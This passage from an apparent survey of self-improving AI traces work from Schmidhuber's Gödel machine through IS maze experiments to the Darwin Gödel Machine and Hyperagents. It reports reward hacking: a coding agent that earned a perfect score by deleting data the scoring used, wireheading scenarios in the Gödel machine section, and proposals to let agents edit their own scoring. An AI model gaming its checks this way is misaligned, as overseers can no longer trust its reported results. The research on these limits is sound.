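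A researcher could test this by copying a learner that has mastered the fourth formula. The researcher would keep the copy's probabilities for arithmetic but reset those for IncProb, its arguments and EndSelfMod to their original values. If the unaltered learner mastered the fifth formula sooner than the copy, in enough runs to rule out luck, its learned habits of self-change would have helped. The two kinds of knowledge share the same cells, so they would be difficult to separate cleanly.

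## From track record to proof: the Gödel machine and later tests, 2003 to 2026

A learner that uses IS makes a change first and evaluates it later. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) reversed this order. A Gödel machine may rewrite any part of its own software, but only after proving that the rewrite will be useful. It is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed mathematical statements that refer to themselves.

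Schmidhuber objected that testing takes up the learner's lifetime. The full value of a way of behaving depends on everything that happens afterwards, so a learner would have time for only one complete test. SSA avoids this problem by treating every evaluation as provisional. A proof can establish the value of a behaviour before the learner tries it, and checking a finished proof is quick even if it concerns the next fifty years.

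### The test for a rewrite

A Gödel machine starts by running two programs in parallel. One interacts with the environment and can be any ordinary learner. Schmidhuber suggests that IS or Lenat's methods could serve at first. The other program searches for proofs, starting from axioms, which are statements accepted without proof. These describe the hardware, the initial software, the environment, and the rewards and costs of actions. They also include a utility function, a formula for what the machine is designed to maximise, typically the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life.

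The searcher looks for a rewriting program together with a proof of this statement about some future moment *t*:

utility if the rewriting program runs at time *t* > utility if it does not.

When the searcher finds such a proof, a short routine confirms that the proof's last line has the right form and that *t* has not passed. The routine then hands control to the rewriting program, which nothing else can start.

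The right-hand side of the inequality makes the proof harder. If the rewrite doesn't run, the machine keeps searching and may find a better one, so the proof has to show that changing now is better than waiting. If the rewrite replaces the searcher, the proof must also account for the later rewrites that the new searcher will make. A single proof therefore covers every level of self-improvement, a goal Schmidhuber had pursued since his 1987 thesis.

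Suppose the maze program could replace its 10-point step with a 50-point one. Under SSA, it would make the change and later compare its escape rates. As a Gödel machine, it would first have to prove from its axioms that the larger step leads to more escapes over the rest of its life. If the axioms contain little information about mazes, it won't find a proof, and it will keep the 10-point step no matter how well the 50-point step would have worked.

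Some changes are much easier to justify. If a rewrite takes 200 steps and saves 200,000 steps of proof search, the machine only has to show that its expected reward is higher with the rewrite than without it, and doesn't need to calculate either value. Schmidhuber expected many of the machine's improvements to be limited ones like this.

### What proof gains and what it costs

The new rule would prevent some of SSA's mistakes. A machine whose axioms described stairs and broken robots could reject a policy that drives down a staircase, whereas SSA acts only after the fall. The machine also would not keep a harmful change just because of a run of easy mazes. It could even act sensibly where it has no track record. In Schmidhuber's example, it is 8 p.m., the fridge is empty, and the shops close at 8:30. The machine can prove that it should set off now without working out the best route first.

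Schmidhuber considers the rule much more powerful in theory than either SSA or Lenat's program, which he calls "human-assisted" and "non-autonomous".

He also answers the worry that the machine might give itself a bogus utility function that promises enormous rewards. The machine can replace its utility function only if it proves that the replacement is useful according to the current one, so it would gain nothing by writing 999 beside its own name. It also cannot forge a proof the way H59 forged its credit record, because the only instructions that can alter a proof cannot insert a false line.

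But this protection covers only what the formula specifies. In one of Schmidhuber's sample axioms, the total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular bits, which only outside inputs can change, are both 1. If rocking back and forth beside a maze's exit sets those bits, the machine could prove that it should rock for the rest of its life. Schmidhuber mentions a similar case, in which the machine gets the most reward by repeating one action that stimulates a pleasure centre, so it may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. He calls such environments uninteresting, but an axiom that describes the reward signal instead of the task could make the machine behave the same way in an interesting one.

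The Gödel machine also protects its test differently from SSA. Schmidhuber stresses that all of its software can be modified. The hardware reserves a few things, such as the clock, but a rewrite can replace even the routine that checks proofs, provided it first passes that routine's check. If the axioms are wrong, a disastrous rewrite can pass with a valid proof, and the design has no equivalent of the stack that lets SSA undo some mistakes by restoring the old version. SSA also needs no description of the environment.

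Gödel's results impose another limit. Any consistent set of axioms that a program can list and that includes ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine may have to ignore some useful rewrites because it can't prove they are useful. Schmidhuber replies that people are no better off, since they can't prove those statements from the same axioms either. But people and learners with SSA can try a change without a proof and see what happens.

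The search for proofs may also take far too long. The initial searcher uses Levin search to test programs that write proofs, and it takes longer to reach less probable programs. In a language with 10 equally likely instructions, a program of 30 instructions has a probability of 1 in 10³⁰. The search would take about 10³⁰ steps to reach the first step of that program, or some 30 trillion years at a billion steps a second. The machine could speed up its searcher, but it would first have to use the slow searcher to find the proof for that change.

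Schmidhuber reports no working machine in the paper. He closes by asking which useful theorems a builder should supply as extra axioms so that the searcher doesn't have to prove them from scratch.

### IS against a deep learner, 2019

Later researchers went back to judging changes by results. *Learning to learn with active adaptive perception*, from the University of Southampton, reports the most thorough later test of IS. The test used ten easy and ten difficult mazes, generated on a grid of 13 by 13 squares. The shortest route to the goal was 4 to 8 steps in the easy mazes and 11 to 30 in the difficult ones. The learner could sense only which of the four neighbouring squares were free. When it reached the goal, it received one point and was moved back to a starting square, with no signal that a trial had ended. Each run lasted 5 million steps in an easy maze and 80 million in a difficult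 one.

The researchers compared plain IS, checked by SSA, with a deep recurrent Q-network, a neural network with a memory that learns by Q-learning and trains repeatedly on stored samples of its past experience. They also built hybrids. In one, the IS policy could edit the weights of a small network and use its output as advice, and SSA could undo the edits. In another, the policy decided when to follow the deep network.

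The table shows how fast each learner was collecting reward by the end of its life, as a percentage of the best possible rate.

| Learner | Easy mazes | Difficult, fixed start | Difficult, random start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain IS | just over 30 | 2.5 | 2 |
| IS editing a small network | just over 30 | 10 | 8 |
| Deep network alone | about 70 | about 40 | about 40 |
| IS controlling the deep network | just over 60 | 40 | 50 |

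At 2.5 per cent of the best rate, plain IS took roughly 40 steps for every step of the shortest route. The researchers looked at its choices on each square and found that its progress had stalled at little more than a preference for one direction. This supports the suspicion that the 1995 grid learner also relied on a habit of moving roughly the right way. The Southampton learner moved closer to the goal on about a third of its steps, slightly less often than a learner acting at random.

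The deep network did much better on average. Early on, it learned a nearly ideal path in four of the ten difficult mazes, but in the others it often got trapped in side corridors, where it filled its store of experiences with useless ones and then trained on them. Two mazes still caused trouble at the end. Plain IS got stuck less often, though the difference was not quite statistically significant. The hybrid that could ignore the deep network used it mainly near the goal, where its output was good, and relied on a general sense of direction in the corridors.

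These results suggest that plain IS was limited partly by its instructions. It could in principle have used its arithmetic and memory operations to combine observations into a representation of its location, but it never found a useful way to do so. Editing a small network roughly quadrupled its final rate in the difficult mazes, with the same SSA evaluating the changes. The researchers also gave the learner ten extra copies of each instruction that changes a probability. This made little consistent difference to plain IS. Its lifetime average fell in one of the four conditions, stayed level in another, and rose slightly in the other two.

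SSA had weaknesses too. In one hybrid, it seemed to keep slightly harmful additions to the network because they belonged to the same series of changes as very helpful ones, and SSA let those changes survive together. The researchers also point out that the stack can in principle grow without limit, and that blind trial and error produces many failed changes because the learner has no good model of the world to predict their effects.

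The comparison put IS at a disadvantage by counting only moves as time, whereas SSA was designed to count the learner's calculations as well. Most IS runs in the difficult mazes took 20 to 60 hours of computing, while the deep network took 40 to 50 days. By the end, the deep network collected reward about 16 to 20 times as fast per move as IS, but it also used at least 16 times as much computing time as most IS runs. Which learner did better therefore depends on whether saving moves or saving computing time matters more.

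### Self-modifying networks in 2022

Schmidhuber's neural networks of the early 1990s, which had existed only on paper, also returned in a practical form. The original scheme looked up one numbered connection at a time. *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself* (Irie, Schlag and colleagues, 2022) replaced it with a network that stores its weights in a table, or matrix, and changes many of them at once.

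At each step, the matrix turns the input into an output, two patterns called a key and a query, and a number that sets the size of the change. The network looks up what the matrix currently returns for the key and for the query, and then applies a rule of this form:

new matrix = old matrix + step size × (result for query − result for key) × key.

The last multiplication pairs every number in the difference with every number in the key, so ten numbers in each would produce a hundred weight changes. Afterwards, when the matrix receives the key, it returns something closer to the query's result. Because the same matrix produces the keys, queries and step sizes, the change also affects how the matrix will change itself next time.

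Irie and colleagues tested the network on learning from a few labelled examples and on several computer-generated games, and reported competitive results. *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* (2023) later used the same kind of matrix for networks that have to learn a series of tasks. According to that paper, outside training adjusts only the starting weights, so the safeguard is the same as in 1993.

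Louis Kirsch and Schmidhuber tried to do without that outside training in *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning* (2022). Their network modifies itself, and a simple routine gives more running time to the versions that have earned more reward. A version that earns 0.2 points a step runs longer than one that earns 0.1, so it has more chances to produce modified successors. The method worked for choosing among slot machines and for simple control tasks. Like SSA, it relies on a reward record that the network doesn't write, but it favours good versions instead of undoing bad changes.

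### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to programs built around large language models. They kept the name of Schmidhuber's design but dropped its central requirement, a proof that a change will help before the program makes it. They consider such a proof impossible in practice for most changes to an AI system. For example, an extra tool for running tests may help an agent that uses one language model but confuse an agent that uses another. A better theorem prover would not remove this difficulty, because nobody has axioms for predicting how a language model will respond to a new tool.

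Their system improves coding agents. An agent here is a Python program that calls a language model, passes it instructions and tools, and carries out the actions it chooses. The first agent had just two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. The system then repeats these steps:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
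2. It uses the logs of the parent's test results to propose one new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks and, if it does well enough, more.
5. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

The main difference from SSA is that an agent doesn't have to beat its parent to enter the archive. A worse agent may be one edit away from a much better one, and the best agent in one experiment had two ancestors that scored below their own parents. The archive can keep weaker agents because, unlike an IS learner with its single life, its agents are separate copies that anyone can rerun on the same tasks.

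After 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench, which tests repairs to real software, had risen from 20 to 50 per cent. The score on Polyglot, which has exercises in several programming languages, rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. Among other things, the agents had learned to replace a single passage instead of a whole file, and to make several attempts and choose the best.

Luck must have raised some of these scores, because the system picks the highest of many, and on 60 tasks chance alone typically moves a score of 40 per cent by about six points. But the gains carried over to tests that were not used in the selection. The best agent from the SWE-bench experiment scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, about twice the first agent's score.

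Zhang and colleagues also ran the comparison missing from the IS experiments. In one version, the original agent made all the changes, so agents could get better at the tasks but not at editing their successors. That version improved at first but soon levelled off. Self-modification therefore seems to have contributed something beyond ordinary search, at least where the task and the editing are both programming.

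The agent can edit its own instructions, tools and way of working, but it cannot change the language model, the choice of parents, the archive or the scoring. These limits didn't rule out false success. In a side experiment meant to stop the language model from reporting tool use that never happened, one agent got a perfect score by removing information that the scoring relied on, without fixing the fault. Like H59, it left the scoring calculation alone and corrupted its inputs. It did this even though the researchers had hidden the checking code from it, and they found such cases more common when the code was visible.

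### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor to this system from a group that includes Schmidhuber, scores an agent by the results of all its descendants. Suppose agent A solves 40 per cent of the tasks and its three offspring solve 35, 36 and 38 per cent. Agent B solves 36 per cent, but its offspring solve 41, 44 and 47 per cent. A system that ranks agents by their own scores would favour A, while one that ranks them by their descendants' scores would favour B. SSA also evaluated an early change partly by the later changes it made possible, although it had only one line of descent to learn from.

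According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel group proved that, under certain assumptions, a system with access to the true value of this measure could simulate a Gödel machine. The theorem connects track records to proof, but a real system has to estimate the value from a few descendants, because most of the possible ones don't exist yet. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) therefore describes the measure as a guide that approximates the Gödel-machine ideal.

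### Making the improver editable

The Darwin Gödel Machine still had a handwritten routine that turned test results into instructions for what the agent should improve. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, made this routine editable. A hyperagent has one part that does the task and another that rewrites the program and can rewrite itself.

| System | What it can change | What stays fixed |
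|---|---|---|
| Gödel machine | all its software, after a proof | parts reserved by the hardware, such as the clock |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | the agent's instructions, tools and way of working | language model, routine that proposes improvements, choice of parents, archive, scoring |
| Hyperagents | the same, and the way it proposes and makes changes | language model, choice of parents, tasks, scoring |

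The rule for choosing parents gives each agent the weight

1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − midpoint))) × 1 / (1 + number of working offspring),

where the midpoint is the average of the three best scores. If the midpoint is 0.45, an agent that scores 0.50 and has three offspring gets a weight of about 0.16. An agent that scores 0.30 and has none gets 0.18, so the weaker agent is slightly more likely to be the next parent. The rule gives neglected agents a chance, and no hyperagent in the main experiments could alter it in its own favour.

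Zhang and colleagues ran each method five times. The median test score for predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers rose from 0 to 0.71. When the original rewriting part did all the editing, the median stayed at 0. The researchers acknowledge that the starting score exaggerates the improvement, because the first agent failed to give its answers in the required form. A Darwin Gödel Machine adapted to the task by hand reached 0.59, and the difference from 0.71 was not statistically significant.

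Their most informative experiment separates skill at a task from skill at making improvements, which nobody had managed to do for IS. They took hyperagents that had practised reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, and moved them to marking solutions to difficult mathematics problems. In some runs they transferred only the part that does the task, and in others only the part that rewrites the program. They then froze the rewriting part and let it change the task part for 50 rounds.

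| Parts transferred | Median gain in test score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00 |
| Task part only | 0.10 |
| Rewriting part only | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63 |

This is much better evidence of learning to learn than the IS experiments provided, because what the rewriting part learned in two fields helped in a third. The useful habits included keeping notes and comparing scores across generations. One hyperagent noted that its latest version accepted 94 per cent of papers and that its accuracy had fallen from 61 to 52 per cent, and it planned a correction. A hyperagent could write false scores in its notes, but the notes guide only its own edits. Parents are selected using separate scores, so a false note wouldn't bring it credit as H59's false signature did.

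Earlier experience mostly helped the hyperagents improve faster. After 200 rounds in which everything editable could keep changing, hyperagents with earlier experience reached 0.64 and those without it reached 0.61, a difference that chance could explain. The marking task also began with the same formatting failure, so some of the transferred skill may have been the ability to get past it. Zhang and colleagues say they have not shown self-improvement that keeps accelerating.

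They kept selection and scoring fixed partly for safety and partly to make the experiments more stable. But they regard this as a limit on self-improvement and suggest letting future hyperagents change both. They have already begun letting hyperagents change the rule for choosing parents, and describe the first results as preliminary.
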